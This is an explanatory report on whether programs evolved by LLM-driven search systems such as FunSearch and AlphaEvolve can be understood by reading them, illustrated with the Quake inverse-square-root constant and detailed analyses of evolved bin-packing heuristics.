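# Readable Code That Nobody Can Explain: Machine-Generated Programs and the Limits of Reading Them

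## What reading a program tells you and what it leaves out

Evolutionary program search finds computer programs automatically. A language model rewrites existing programs, an automatic test scores the rewrites, and the best become the starting point for the next round. Google DeepMind brought the method to wide attention in December 2023 with FunSearch, a system that found new constructions in combinatorics and new rules for packing items into bins. Such a search produces ordinary source code, which developers of these systems consider an advantage over a neural network, whose behaviour depends on numerical weights that nobody can read. Fawzi and Romera Paredes (2023) wrote in *FunSearch* that the system "isn't a black box" because it generates programs that "describe how those solutions were arrived at".

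Recent work still claims that people can understand and check machine-generated programs by reading them. Google DeepMind (2025) credited an evolved scheduling rule for its data centres with "interpretability, debuggability, predictability". Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues (2026) evolved Python programs that predict how people and language models play rock-paper-scissors. In *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs*, they argued that researchers can analyse and check such programs as they would any scientific hypothesis.

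A person can step through twenty lines of Python, port them to another machine and fix a bug in them, none of which they can do with a table of weights. But they can do all of this without knowing why the program works. Herrmann and Pallez (2025), in *An In-depth Study of LLM Contributions to the Bin Packing Problem*, examined the bin-packing rules that FunSearch and a successor had produced and judged them human-readable but "largely opaque even to domain experts".

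### How the search works

The user supplies an evaluator, which automatically tests and scores each candidate program, and a seed program, which can be as crude as a function that always returns the same number.

One problem in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) is to find a network of 50 points with as many connecting lines as possible and no closed loops of three or four lines. The evaluator runs the candidate program, counts the lines in the network it produces, subtracts a penalty for any forbidden loops and returns the result.

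From there the machine runs alone. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, the white paper on DeepMind's successor to FunSearch, fit the core of the loop into six lines of pseudocode, which come to this:

1. The system draws a parent program from its database, along with a few other programs as inspiration.
2. It builds a prompt out of these programs, their scores and some instructions.
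3. The language model answers with an edit: a passage to find in the parent and a passage to put in its place.
4. The system applies the edit, which yields a child program.
5. The evaluator runs the child and scores it.
6. The child goes into the database with its score attached.

Selection happens when parents are drawn, with high-scoring programs more likely to be chosen. Liang, He and colleagues (2026) explain in *EvoMaestro* that many systems also split the population into "islands" that evolve separately, to keep it varied. Systems differ considerably in scale. FunSearch evolved a single function of up to 10 or 20 lines and needed millions of samples from its language model. AlphaEvolve evolves whole files of up to hundreds of lines and needs only thousands of samples.

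No one in this loop has to give a reason for an edit. An edit that raises the score gets the same credit whether it captures something true about the problem or uses a number that happens to suit the test cases. Novikov and colleagues print a long set of changes that AlphaEvolve made, over 15 successive mutations, to a program that searches for faster ways of multiplying matrices. One change multiplies the size of the random starting values by 0.2. According to a comment in the code, smaller starting values should encourage solutions of low rank, meaning ones with fewer multiplications, but that doesn't explain the choice of 0.2.

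Users can ask for simplicity as well as performance. AlphaEvolve can have another language model grade properties such as simplicity and include the grade among the other scores. Wang and colleagues included Halstead effort in their scoring, a formula that estimates how long a programmer would need to understand a piece of code from the number and variety of its operators and operands. Fawzi and Romera Paredes stress that FunSearch favours very short programs. These methods make code easier to read but do much less to explain why it works. The Halstead formula, for instance, counts a numerical constant as one operand whether its value is 2 or 0.8173. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they optimized their programs to predict behaviour and that the programs may not match whatever actually causes it.

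Some uses produce programs that are hard even to read. Georgiev and colleagues mostly ran AlphaEvolve in what they call search mode, where the evolved program searches for a good mathematical object under a time limit instead of constructing one directly. They concede that the resulting programs are not easy to interpret. Mathematicians can still study the object itself, which may be all that matters to them, but that doesn't help someone who wants to use the program.

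### Three questions about a program

People who open an evolved program may want to know quite different things:

- What does this line do?
- What will the program do on a new input?
- Why does it beat the alternatives, and when will it stop beating them?

Reading a program tells you what each line does, more or less by definition. Predicting what the program will do on a new input is harder, though anyone with the code can run it and see, one input at a time. Much of the explanation for why the program succeeds lies outside the code, because success means doing better than other programs over some range of inputs. The code doesn't contain those other programs and usually doesn't specify the range.

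Code is *readable* when a competent programmer can say what each line does, and *explained* when someone can say why it beats the alternatives and predict where it will stop beating them. The usual term in the literature, "interpretable", can mean either.

Kim, Khanna and Koyejo (2016) give a well-known definition of interpretability in *Examples are not Enough, Learn to Criticize! Criticism for Interpretability*. They call a method interpretable when the people who use it can "correctly and efficiently predict" what it will produce. The word "efficiently" matters because a person with enough paper and patience could compute the output of any program or neural network by hand without understanding it.

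The definition came with a small experiment in which participants saw pictures of animals sorted into groups and had to assign a new picture to one of the groups. They were right 87.5% of the time when they saw a few typical examples of each group together with a few odd ones. When they saw the complete set of pictures, they were right 56% of the time and took longest to answer. Jitkrittum (2017), presenting the paper to a reading group, pointed out that there were only three or four participants, so the percentages are weak evidence. Still, the complete set, which is comparable to a program listing, did not help them.

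Herrmann and Pallez made this definition more demanding. Kim and colleagues had tested predictions of single outcomes, but Herrmann and Pallez asked whether someone looking at an evolved packing rule could have predicted that it would outperform the standard one. A program can pass one test and fail the other, because a reader may work out exactly which bin a rule will choose for the next item without knowing why choosing bins that way uses fewer of them.

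In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) distinguished between simulatable and decomposable models. A model is *simulatable* if a person can take the input and the parameters and step through every calculation in reasonable time. It is *decomposable* if every input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. Lipton did not think a familiar format guarantees either property, because a long enough list of rules or a deep enough decision tree can be less transparent than a compact neural network.

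A model can pass both of Lipton's tests and still leave out important information. Lipton retells the case of a model that predicted which pneumonia patients would die and assigned a *lower* risk to those who also had asthma. Anyone could understand a line that said this. The association was real, because doctors treated patients with asthma more aggressively and they died less often as a result. A hospital that used the model to decide who needed aggressive treatment would therefore have withheld it from the patients whose risk was low because they received it. To foresee this, a reader had to know how hospitals treated patients with asthma, which the model did not show.

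The Danish computer scientist Peter Naur had made a similar point about ordinary software three decades earlier. In *Programming as Theory Building* (1985), he argued that the main product of programming is a theory in the programmers' heads, and that the program text is secondary. By "theory" he meant a practical understanding that lets someone do things and also justify them. A programmer who has the theory of a program can explain how each part relates to the world outside the program and why it is written the way it is, and can change the program sensibly when the demands on it change.

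Naur's evidence came from a compiler, a program that translates source code into machine instructions. One group had written it, and a second group wanted to extend it to a slightly larger language. The second group had the full annotated text and plenty of written design discussion, and was highly motivated. Even so, in several major cases it ignored facilities that the documentation discussed at length and proposed patches that would have wrecked the design. The first group spotted the trouble at once and offered simple solutions within the existing structure. About ten years later, after other programmers had taken over without access to the first group, the old structure was still visible, but many additions had made it useless.

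Naur's compiler story is only an anecdote, and he tells it to support a thesis, but it challenges the view that source code explains itself. Evolved code is arguably harder to explain than Naur's compiler, because a group of people knew why the compiler was written as it was, and there may be no such group to ask about an evolved program.

In many systems, the language model describes what each edit is meant to achieve, and Liang and colleagues found that these descriptions help readers. They showed a finished run of 50 programs to eight engineers and researchers, all proficient readers of code. The participants consistently reported that code and scores did not convey the strategy behind each program, and two of them called the descriptions the most useful thing on the screen. An expert on the research team habitually pasted the code into ChatGPT to ask what the idea was. The study was small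 and tested only one interface, which made the descriptions hard to find. A more basic limitation is that the model writes each description before the evaluator runs, so the description can give the intention behind an edit but not the cause of the score that followed.

*Back to the Beginning of Heuristic Design* (2026) describes the usual search as one where interpretation comes last, when somebody inspects the winning code. It proposes reversing that order, so that the search first evolves statements of design knowledge and then writes code to match them. The paper also grants that the stated knowledge may be incomplete, or that the code may not implement it properly, so a reader still has to check the two against each other.

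### What it takes to explain a constant

A short piece of human-written code shows what a successful explanation looks like. Video games constantly need the value of 1/√x, for instance to scale an arrow to length one when computing light on a surface. The source code of the game Quake III contains a famous shortcut for it. The function takes the 32 bits that store x, treats them as if they were a whole number *i*, and executes this line:

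```
i = 0x5f3759df - (i >> 1);
```

The code then treats the result as an ordinary fractional number again, which is close to 1/√x. A final line improves the guess. The strange line has the comment "what the fuck?" beside it, which Durian Software's *How to write your next math function in the style of John Carmack* reproduces.

The line is easy to read. The operation `i >> 1` shifts the bits one place to the right, which halves the number, and the computer subtracts the result from a constant written in base 16. A programmer can simulate the whole function on paper in a few minutes. But nobody can tell from the text why that constant, or any constant, should turn a halving and a subtraction into a reciprocal square root. A number like this, written into code with no stated reason for its value, is called a magic constant.

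The reason lies in how computers store fractional numbers. Any positive x can be written as 2^e · (1 + m), where e is a whole number and m lies between 0 and 1. The standard 32-bit format stores e + 127 in one group of bits and m in the 23 bits after it. Read as a plain whole number, the same bits amount to

I(x) = 2²³ · (e + 127 + m).

Compare this with the logarithm of x, which is log₂ x = e + log₂(1 + m). The curve log₂(1 + m) meets the straight line m at both ends of the range and never rises more than about 0.086 above it in between. So log₂(1 + m) is roughly m + σ, where σ is a small correction that spreads the error around. Putting this in gives the key fact, which Algorithmica's *Fast Inverse Square Root* sets out in the same way:

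I(x) ≈ 2²³ · (log₂ x + 127 − σ).

The bits of a number, read as an integer, are approximately its logarithm, stretched and shifted. And logarithms make roots easy. If y = 1/√x, then log₂ y = −½ · log₂ x. Writing both logarithms in terms of the integers and rearranging gives

I(y) ≈ (3/2) · 2²³ · (127 − σ) − ½ · I(x).

The line of code computes this formula. The term ½ · I(x) is the shift, and everything before it is the constant. The constant would be 0x5f400000 with σ = 0, and it is 0x5f3759df with σ at about 0.04505.

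This produces a decent but rough guess. For x = 16 the true answer is 0.25 and the line gives 0.241553. The last line then applies one step of Newton's method, a standard way to improve an approximate solution, by replacing y with y · (1.5 − 0.5 · x · y²). For x = 16 that gives about 0.2496. The mathematician Chris Lomont tested the function on all floating-point values and reports in *Fast Inverse Square Root* that the largest relative error is 3.44% before the Newton step and 0.175% after it. In a quick test in 2003, the function ran about four times as fast as the plain calculation.

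Lomont had found an earlier explanation online, by David Eberly, and judged it illuminating and nearly right, but wrong. Eberly had described the trick as a single straight-line approximation, but it consists of several straight pieces and approximates a slightly different function depending on whether the exponent is even or odd. Lomont's own account was easier to trust because its predictions could be tested. The predicted maximum error of the first guess was 3.43758%, and a test over all values gave 3.43756%.

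An explanation of this kind also helps a programmer predict where the code will fail and how to repair it. Lomont's analysis shows that the constant must begin with the digits 5f, because no other choice could keep the error of the first guess below one eighth. It also shows that the constant works for only one storage format, and it gives the replacement for 64-bit numbers, 0x5fe6ec85e7de30da. The analysis does not explain why the code was four times faster, because that depended on how long a division and a square root took on the machines of the day, which the derivation does not cover.

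The last few digits are harder to explain. Lomont calculated which constant gives the best first guess and expected it to be more accurate than the original. It was more accurate before the Newton step but less accurate afterwards. Lomont then tried constants near the original one by one and found a slightly better one.

| Constant | How Lomont came by it | Largest error of first guess | Largest error after one Newton step |
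|---|---|---|---|
| 0x5f3759df | from the original code | 3.43756% | 0.175228% |
| 0x5f37642f | derived, to minimize the error of the first guess | 3.42128% | 0.177585% |
| 0x5f375a86 | trial of nearby values | 3.43652% | 0.175124% |

So even for one of the most carefully studied lines of code, theory gives only the constant's form and approximate size, and the rest comes from trial and error. Lomont left open why the best first guess does not lead to the best final result, and whether the unknown author had derived the number or "just guessed and tested" it. The origin of a number found by evolutionary search is less mysterious, because the method works by proposing values and keeping the ones that score well.

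### Where the opacity comes from

The square-root function has one puzzling number, which can be explained using a published storage format. Evolved programs often have several magic constants in a single formula, used as weights, exponents and scaling factors, and there may be no simple fact like the logarithm that explains them.

Tuned thresholds cause a different problem. These are cut-offs at which the program changes its behaviour, with values that were kept because they scored well in tests. A line such as "if less than 7 units of space remain, use this bin" is easy to understand. But the best cut-off depends on the sizes of the items that arrive, so the number partly reflects the test data, and the code may not indicate which data were used.

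Special cases can also interact. Each branch of a program may be short and sensible on its own, but its effect can depend on which inputs earlier branches have already taken, or on how another part of the program has changed the scores. A reader can therefore understand every branch and still not know what deleting one would do.

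## Two bin-packing rules found by FunSearch

The programs that FunSearch evolved for bin packing contain both tuned thresholds and interacting parts. Bin packing is the problem of fitting items of various sizes into as few fixed-size bins as possible. Companies face it when they cut lengths of material from stock or assign jobs to machines in a computing cluster. In the *online* version, items arrive one at a time, and the packer must place each one before seeing the next. Nobody can guarantee the best packing without knowing what comes later, so people use heuristics, which are quick rules that usually give good answers.

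Three simple heuristics serve as the usual yardsticks:

- **FirstFit** puts the item in the first open bin that has room for it.
- **BestFit** puts it in the open bin with the least free space, among those with room.
- **WorstFit** puts it in the open bin with the most free space.

FirstFit, BestFit and WorstFit all open a new bin only when no open bin has room. Suppose three open bins have 50, 35 and 80 units free, in that order, and an item of size 30 arrives. FirstFit puts it in the bin with 50, BestFit in the bin with 35 and WorstFit in the bin with 80.

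Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023) introduced FunSearch in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*. They fixed the outer packing program and let the search evolve only its *priority function*, a formula that scores each option so that the program can choose the one with the highest score. The function takes the item's size and the free space in each bin that can hold it, and returns one score per bin. The search started from BestFit, in which the score is minus the space that would be left over, so the tightest fit scores highest.

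The FunSearch team ran the search separately on two kinds of item sizes. Herrmann and Pallez call the two winning rules c12 and c14, after their places in the supplement to the FunSearch paper. Their analysis, published in October 2025 and revised in June 2026, uses the rules to test the claim that FunSearch produces interpretable programs, with very different results for each rule.

### c12, a ladder of thresholds

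FunSearch evolved c12 for bins of capacity 150 and items whose sizes are whole numbers spread evenly from 20 to 100. The rule works out how much space each bin would have left after taking the item, and then looks up a score. The supplement to the FunSearch paper prints it as a chain of eleven branches, which amount to this:

| Space left after placing the item | Score |
|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 |
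| 4 or 5 | 2 |
| 6 or 7 | 1 |
| 8 or 9 | 0.9 |
| 10 to 12 | 0.95 |
| 13 to 15 | 0.97 |
| 16 to 18 | 0.98 |
| 19 or 20 | 0.98 |
| 21 | 0.98 |
| 22 or more | 0.99 |

A programmer can say at once what each line does. The outer program picks the bin with the highest score, so a lead of 0.01 has the same effect as a lead of 3. The slow rise from 0.9 to 0.99 can therefore decide which bin is chosen, although it looks like only a mild preference for larger gaps.

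An empty bin holds 150 units and the largest item is 100, so placing an item in an empty bin always leaves at least 50 units and scores 0.99. Since an empty bin is always available, an option that scores 0.9 to 0.98 can never win. This makes the rule much simpler than its table. If some bin would have 7 units or fewer left, c12 uses one of the tightest. Otherwise it takes the first bin that would have at least 22 units left, which may be a new one, so it never leaves a gap of 8 to 21 units.

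Most of the middle of the ladder is dead code, which a programmer could delete without changing what the program does. Herrmann and Pallez point out that the five branches from "8 or 9" to "19 or 20" are unnecessary. Without them, bins in that range would fall through to the next test, which asks whether 21 units or fewer remain, and would score 0.98 and lose to the empty bin as before. The test for 21 has to stay, because otherwise the same bins would drop to the final branch, score 0.99 and become eligible. Three branches return 0.98, and a reader who removes the wrong one while tidying the ladder will change the rule.

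Romera-Paredes and colleagues had already lightly edited the printed functions for readability, according to the supplement, by removing unused lines, renaming variables and adding comments. The five branches remained, presumably because the computer runs them all the time, even though the scores they return never affect the choice.

Avoiding gaps of 8 to 21 can keep space usable. Suppose an item of 40 arrives and the only open bin has 58 units free. BestFit puts the item there and leaves 18 units, too few for any later item because the smallest is 20. Under c12 that bin scores 0.98 and an empty bin scores 0.99, so the item goes into a new bin and the old one keeps its 58 units. A later item of 51 to 58 would fill the old bin or nearly fill it, and an item of 20 to 36 would leave enough room for another.

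Herrmann and Pallez compared the two rules on 1,000 random sequences of 500 items and found an average gain of 2.0% for c12. They then wrote a smoothed version with only two cut-offs. It applies BestFit to bins that would have less than 7 units left, and otherwise applies FirstFit to bins that would have more than 21 left. The two versions differ in border cases such as gaps of 4 and 5, which c12 scores equally, while the smoothed version chooses the smaller gap. The smoothed version performed about as well as c12, so the other numbers in c12 seem to contribute little or nothing.

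They offer two hypotheses about where the gain comes from. The first is that it comes from not leaving a lot of unusable space in bins. No item is smaller than 20, so a bin with a gap below 20 can't take another item. The second is that the gain depends on the number of items, because keeping a bin open helps only if a suitable item arrives later, which is more likely in a long sequence. Their measurements support the second hypothesis, since c12 did worse than BestFit on average on sequences of fewer than about 90 items.

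The results that Romera-Paredes and colleagues had published two years earlier show the same dependence on length. They tested c12 on four standard benchmark sets and reported how many bins each rule used beyond a theoretical minimum, as a percentage:

| Items per sequence | BestFit | c12 | Advantage of c12 (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 5.81% | 5.30% | 0.51 |
| 250 | 6.06% | 4.19% | 1.87 |
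| 500 | 5.37% | 3.11% | 2.26 |
| 1,000 | 4.94% | 2.47% | 2.47 |

The advantage grows quickly and then levels off, as it would if c12 wasted a roughly fixed number of bins (the partly filled ones still open at the end) and saved a roughly constant share of the others. The advantage would then be g − k/n, where n is the number of items. The first and last rows give g ≈ 2.7 and k ≈ 267. With these values, the formula gives 1.7 and 2.2 points for the two middle rows, close to the published figures, and a break-even point at about 98 items, close to the 90 that Herrmann and Pallez observed. The four figures fit this explanation well but don't prove it.

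Romera-Paredes and colleagues took the widening gap as evidence that c12 generalizes to longer sequences than those it was trained on. They were right, but the rule doesn't generalize to much shorter ones. The search could not have revealed this, because FunSearch evolved the rule on sequences of 120 items and its developers picked the best candidates on sequences of 250, both above the break-even point. The code never refers to the number of items, so a reader would have to think to ask whether sequence length matters.

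Still, reading c12 mostly succeeded in explaining it. Romera-Paredes and colleagues had noticed in 2023 that several of the evolved rules use the fullest bin "only if the fit is very tight", and they explained in the supplement that BestFit may leave gaps of 18 or 19 units, which no item of 20 or more can fill. Herrmann and Pallez confirmed this explanation and made it more precise. Someone who knows the item sizes can now explain why c12 beats BestFit and predict that it will have trouble with short sequences or many small items. Accepting a small gap is sensible, but the threshold of 7 was tuned, and nobody has derived that particular value.

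The supplement prints a shorter rule that follows the same strategy in a form much harder to recognize. On the same kind of items, it does slightly worse than c12 but still clearly better than BestFit. For an item of size s and a bin with b units free, the rule calculates 1.56b − s − 4 ln b + 0.16, replaces any result larger than s with 0.56s, and reverses the sign. For an item of size 40, arithmetic shows that the rule favours bins that would have 9 or fewer units left, avoids those that would have 10 to 21 left, and treats all roomier bins alike. This is nearly how c12 behaves, but the limits 9 and 21 do not appear in the formula, and they shift with the size of the item. The supplement uses a picture of this rule's finished packing to illustrate the tight-fit strategy.

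### c14, a formula that depends on the order of the bins

The other search used bins of capacity 100 and items from a Weibull distribution, which Romera-Paredes and colleagues chose because it resembles the distributions in many real scheduling problems. They set its shape to 3 and its scale to 45, so item sizes cluster around 40 and few are very small. The gains were larger here. On sequences of 5,000 items, BestFit used 3.98% more bins than the theoretical minimum, and the evolved rule used 0.68% more. On a sequence of 100,000 items, the evolved rule came within 0.03% of the minimum.

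The rule that achieved this, c14, has no ladder and almost no constants. For an item of size s, it does three things:

1. It gives each bin with b units free the score f(b) = (b − c)²/s + b²/s² + b²/s³, where c is the largest free space in any bin. Since an empty bin is always available, c is 100.
2. It reverses the sign of every score except where the item fits exactly. The code is `score[bins > item] *= -1`.
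3. It subtracts from each bin's score the score of the bin before it in the list. The code is `score[1:] -= score[:-1]`.

A graph makes the formula in step 1 easier to understand. The first term dominates, so f is large for nearly full bins and falls as the free space grows, then rises slightly near the end of the range. For an item of size 40, the rise begins at 97.5 units of free space. Step 2 makes all scores negative except those of exact fits. Herrmann and Pallez observe that a program that stopped here would be easy to describe: it would use a bin if the item fitted exactly and otherwise open a new one, because an empty bin normally has the score closest to zero.

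That would pack the bins very poorly, so c14's good performance depends on step 3. Herrmann and Pallez call this step the most opaque part of the rule and say that here they could no longer interpret the program from its code alone.

Take an item of 40 and three bins: one with 45 units free, one with 80 and an empty one with 100. The first two steps are the same whatever the order of the bins. The final scores are not:

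| | Bin with 45 free | Bin with 80 free | Empty bin |
|---|---|---|---|
| f(b) | 76.9 | 14.1 | 6.4 |
| After the change of sign | −76.9 | −14.1 | −6.4 |
| Final score, order 45, 80, empty | −76.9 | **62.8** | 7.7 |
| Final score, order 80, 45, empty | −62.8 | −14.1 | **70.5** |

In the order 45, 80, the bin with 80 comes right after a nearly full one. Subtracting −76.9 raises its score to 62.8, the highest of any bin. In the order 80, 45, the empty bin comes right after the nearly full one and gets the same increase, so the program opens a new bin. Only the order of the bins in the list differs between the two cases, and that order doesn't affect whether an item fits.

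Earlier work on evolved packing rules excluded this kind of behaviour by design. In *Policy Matrix Evolution for Generation of Heuristics*, Özcan and Parkes (2011) used what they call an index policy, which scores each option independently of the others and picks the highest. BestFit and c12 are also index policies, and one can draw them as a graph of score against space, which is not possible for c14.

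Some algebra shows how much the order matters. Suppose an open bin has b units free and the bin before it has p, and the last open bin, just before the first empty one, has l. If no exact fit exists, the open bin beats the first empty bin when

f(p) − f(b) > f(l) − f(100).

Whether c14 uses a bin depends on that bin and two others, p and l, whose contents depend on all the earlier items. A reader can check the inequality for any given list. To know how often it holds over thousands of items, and whether this saves bins, the reader must know what the lists typically look like, and c14's earlier choices affect those lists. The code fully determines the answer, but it is hard to see how anyone would find it without running the program.

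The sign change and the subtraction together favour bins that are nearly empty, which suggested a resemblance to WorstFit. Herrmann and Pallez ran c14 on 50,000 items and compared each choice with the one WorstFit would have made. When neither rule opened a new bin, the two usually chose the same bin. But c14 often opened a new bin when an old one had room, which WorstFit never does.

They then looked only at the items where c14 had opened a new bin and WorstFit would have used an old one, and measured the space that WorstFit would have left in the old bin. It was generally below about 20 units. From this they put together a summary of c14:

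1. If the item fits some bin exactly, use that bin.
2. Otherwise, if some open bin would keep more than about 20 units, use the emptiest of them.
3. Otherwise, open a new bin.

This is close to the behaviour of c12, with a stricter definition of a tight fit and with WorstFit in place of FirstFit. The same two hypotheses can explain the gain. Few items in this distribution are smaller than 20, so a gap smaller than that will probably stay empty. The rule also does worse than BestFit on short sequences, as c12 does, but by a larger margin. The threshold, which Herrmann and Pallez put at 21 in their final discussion, "is not apparent anywhere in the code". Neither 20 nor 21 occurs in c14, and no single operation compares the leftover space with anything.

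The summary is also only approximately *faithful*, meaning that it doesn't always match what c14 computes. Herrmann and Pallez acknowledge that the two differ in a non-negligible number of cases, and the worked example contains one. The bin with 80 units would have 40 left after taking the item, so the summary's rule selects it whichever bin comes first. But c14 opens a new bin when the 80-unit bin comes first.

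They conclude that c14 is not interpretable, because nobody could have predicted from the code that it would beat BestFit. Understanding it took scheduling expertise and several rounds of experiments, and they published only the successful ones. They add that a completely black-box algorithm would have required the same work.

That last claim goes a little too far. Herrmann and Pallez chose WorstFit for the comparison because they had plotted f and worked out what the subtraction does to nearly empty bins. With only a list of c14's decisions, they would have had to guess which of many rules to compare it with. Reading the code led them to a good hypothesis, which they then tested with experiments. Their earlier view was also milder. In a July 2025 workshop talk, *Interpretability of LLM-evolved heuristics*, they concluded that such rules are "(not that easily ?)" interpretable and that interpreting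 them takes human expertise.

### The formula from Evolution of Heuristics

FunSearch soon had competitors. Liu, Tong and colleagues (2024), in *Evolution of Heuristics*, had a language model evolve a description of each idea in words along with the code, and needed only a few thousand queries to the model, far fewer than FunSearch. Their system, EoH, trained on the same five Weibull sequences as c14. For an item of size s and a bin with b units free, its best rule gives the score

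b / ((eᵈ + 0.7) · eᵈ) + (1 − d/b) · √d, plus 0.5 if b > 4s,

where d = b − s is the space left over. Herrmann and Pallez find this less opaque than c14, because the score of a bin doesn't depend on its neighbours, but still hard to explain. They single out the bonus of 0.5 for roomy bins, which applies only when the item is small. A comment beside that line of the program describes it as a term to penalize large bins. Since the program picks the highest score, the line does the opposite.

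The rest of the formula can be understood with some algebra. The factor 1 − d/b equals s/b, and the first term is nearly zero unless the fit is extremely tight. For an item of 40 and a capacity of 100, an empty bin scores about 3.10. A bin that would have 1 unit left scores higher, at 5.39, but one that would have 2 units left scores only 2.05, and scores stay below the empty bin's until the space left reaches 27 units. So for an item of this size the EoH rule also accepts a very tight fit, avoids medium gaps and otherwise uses a bin with plenty of room. This pattern is much easier to find in the formula when one already knows from c12 and c14 what to look for.

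### A replacement with two thresholds

Herrmann and Pallez turned the shared pattern into a rule of their own, which has two adjustable numbers, a and b. (Here b is a threshold and no longer the free space in a bin.)

1. If some bin would keep no more than a units after taking the item, use the tightest such bin.
2. Otherwise, consider the bins that would keep at least b units, and choose among them with one of the standard rules.
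3. If there are none, open a new bin.

They call the versions ab-FirstFit, ab-BestFit and ab-WorstFit, after the standard rule used in the second step. They chose a and b by trying many combinations on sequences from each distribution and keeping the best.

| Items | Replacement | Compared with | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly spread, 20 to 100 | ab-FirstFit, a = 5, b = 24 | c12 | 0.71% |
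| | | BestFit | 2.71% |
| Weibull | ab-WorstFit, a = 1, b = 21 | c14 | 0.12% |
| | | EoH | 0.15% |
| | | BestFit | 3.39% |

The gains over the evolved rules are small. In a packing of 2,000 bins, 0.12% is two or three bins, and Herrmann and Pallez describe the performance of ab-WorstFit and c14 as similar. But c14's complications, including its subtraction of neighbouring scores, are unnecessary, because a rule that ignores the order of the bins and contains no squares or cubes packs at least as well. The subtraction is a roundabout way to get most of the effect of a threshold.

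The tuning took a few minutes on a laptop. Herrmann and Pallez suggested in their talk that, with only two numbers to set, two nested loops might replace the whole evolutionary search. This comparison is somewhat unfair to FunSearch, because someone has to decide which two numbers matter before writing the loops.

Like the numbers in c12, a and b are tuned thresholds, but each has a stated purpose, which gives some idea of its size. For items with sizes spread evenly from x to y, the talk proposed a = x/3 and b = x + 1. With x = 20, these come to about 6.7 and 21, almost exactly the limits in c12. The choice of x + 1 makes sense because a gap smaller than the smallest item is useless, but the reason for x/3 is less obvious. The precise values don't matter much, since Herrmann and Pallez found that several combinations performed about equally well.

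Because the rule is simple, we can also work out how badly it may fail. If all items are much smaller than b, the rule fills each bin until about b units are left, then opens a new bin and leaves the remaining space empty. With bins of capacity c, it uses up to c/(c − b) times as many bins as necessary. For c = 100 and b = 21, that is about 1.27, or 27% too many. Nobody has given a comparable bound for c14. Its performance outside the distribution it was evolved for is known only from tests. In *Beyond the Hype*, Sim, Renau and Hart (2025) found it the worst of ten rules on every data set by their main measure of packing quality.

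### How much credit the search deserves

The replacement makes the evolved rules look clumsy. Herrmann and Pallez conclude from it that the search achieved "empirical optimization" but contributed no new concept, and that bin packing therefore provides too little evidence for the "mathematical discoveries" in the title of the FunSearch paper.

Herrmann and Pallez also argue that beating BestFit doesn't show that the search outdid experts, because no experts seem to have designed rules for the kinds of item sizes that c12 and c14 pack. In most research on online bin packing, the packer doesn't know the distribution of item sizes. Researchers who assumed a known distribution almost always studied sizes spread evenly from zero upwards, which leaves no smallest item to exploit. Herrmann and Pallez found no earlier work on evenly spread sizes with a minimum above zero, or on Weibull sizes. BestFit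 is a general rule that uses no information about future items, while c12 has the minimum size of 20 built into its thresholds, even though that minimum isn't stated in the code.

Romera-Paredes and colleagues ran the Weibull search ten times, and the supplement reports that every run found a rule better than FirstFit and BestFit. On sequences of 10,000 items, the evolved rules used on average 0.44% more bins than the theoretical minimum, compared with 3.90% for BestFit. The ten successes are evidence that FunSearch is reliable, as its developers say. They also suggest that good rules for this problem are not hard to find once somebody looks for them.

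Herrmann and Pallez concede that knowing in advance that a rule better than BestFit existed may have helped them find theirs. They compare this knowledge to having an oracle and call it a major advantage, since researchers usually can't tell whether a better solution exists. They don't count it as insight, though, because the useful patterns were not written in the evolved programs and emerged only from studying how the programs behaved.

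FunSearch's developers could reply that this is how they meant people to use it. Romera-Paredes and colleagues described a process in which the system suggests a solution and researchers examine it and "may note features of interest". Herrmann and Pallez examined two suggestions, noticed that both avoid medium-sized gaps, and used that observation to build a better rule. They say their study seems to support the process the developers envisioned.

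The two sides also use the word "interpretable" differently. Romera-Paredes and colleagues call the programs interpretable because they are easier to read and understand than a list of numbers, which is what most computer searches in mathematics produce. Both rules meet that standard. Under Herrmann and Pallez's stricter test, c12 roughly passes and c14 fails. In this report's terms, both rules are readable. The developers' observation about tight fits explained most of c12, but c14 had no detailed explanation until Herrmann and Pallez ran their experiments.

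That took nearly two years, although the paper was famous. By October 2025, 744 papers had cited it. Herrmann and Pallez counted 91 that mentioned bin packing. Among these they found new search systems and tests of the old rules, but no work that built on c12 or c14.

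## Where the numbers in evolved programs come from

The code of c12 shows which thresholds the search kept, but not which other values it tried or how well they performed. To learn that, someone has to examine the search itself, or change the numbers and test the program again.

Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) did both in *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*. They first assembled EvoTrace, a collection of 121 search runs with 10,672 programs. The runs cover four search systems, five language models and 16 tasks, of which six are mathematical, such as packing circles, and ten come from AtCoder programming contests. For every program, EvoTrace contains the full code, the parent, the score and the exact prompt that produced it. A companion software package, EvoReplay, can therefore restore an earlier moment of a run, change one thing and rerun that step.

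### The most common edit changes a number

Pelleriti and colleagues sorted the edits into nine types:

| Edit type | What the edit does |
|---|---|
| Hyperparameter tuning | changes numbers or settings but not the algorithm |
| Local refinement | adjusts an existing routine without changing its role |
| Architectural change | replaces a core part of the algorithm with a different approach |
| Composition | adds a new component beside the existing ones |
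| Efficiency | does the same work faster |
| Bug fix | corrects a mistake |
| Pruning | removes a component |
| Refactor | reorganises the code without changing what it does |
| External dependency | adds or removes a software library |

A language model labelled the edits and gave about two thirds of them more than one label. One of the researchers labelled 200 edits without seeing the model's answers, and the two sets matched exactly for 74.5% of those edits.

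Hyperparameter tuning was the most frequent type. In the mathematical runs, the best final program typically had 1.70 times as many numbers as the seed program and 1.33 times as many lines, so the code had more numbers per line. The contest runs started from large programs, and their counts of numbers and lines changed little.

Some rarer types of edit were more likely to raise the score. The odds of an improvement were 1.55 times as high for architectural changes, 1.61 times as high for efficiency edits and 3.58 times as high for edits that added or removed a library. The library figure is the least certain because it rests on only 104 edits, and Pelleriti and colleagues report that this was the only type to fail their check of the labels.

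They conclude that most gains come from a few edit types that the search rarely tries. Their other figures suggest a larger role for the programs' numbers. Tuning edits were 1.32 times as common among edits that set a new best score as among all edits, and 1.27 times as common in the ancestry of the final programs. But many of these edits also changed something else, which may have raised the score instead.

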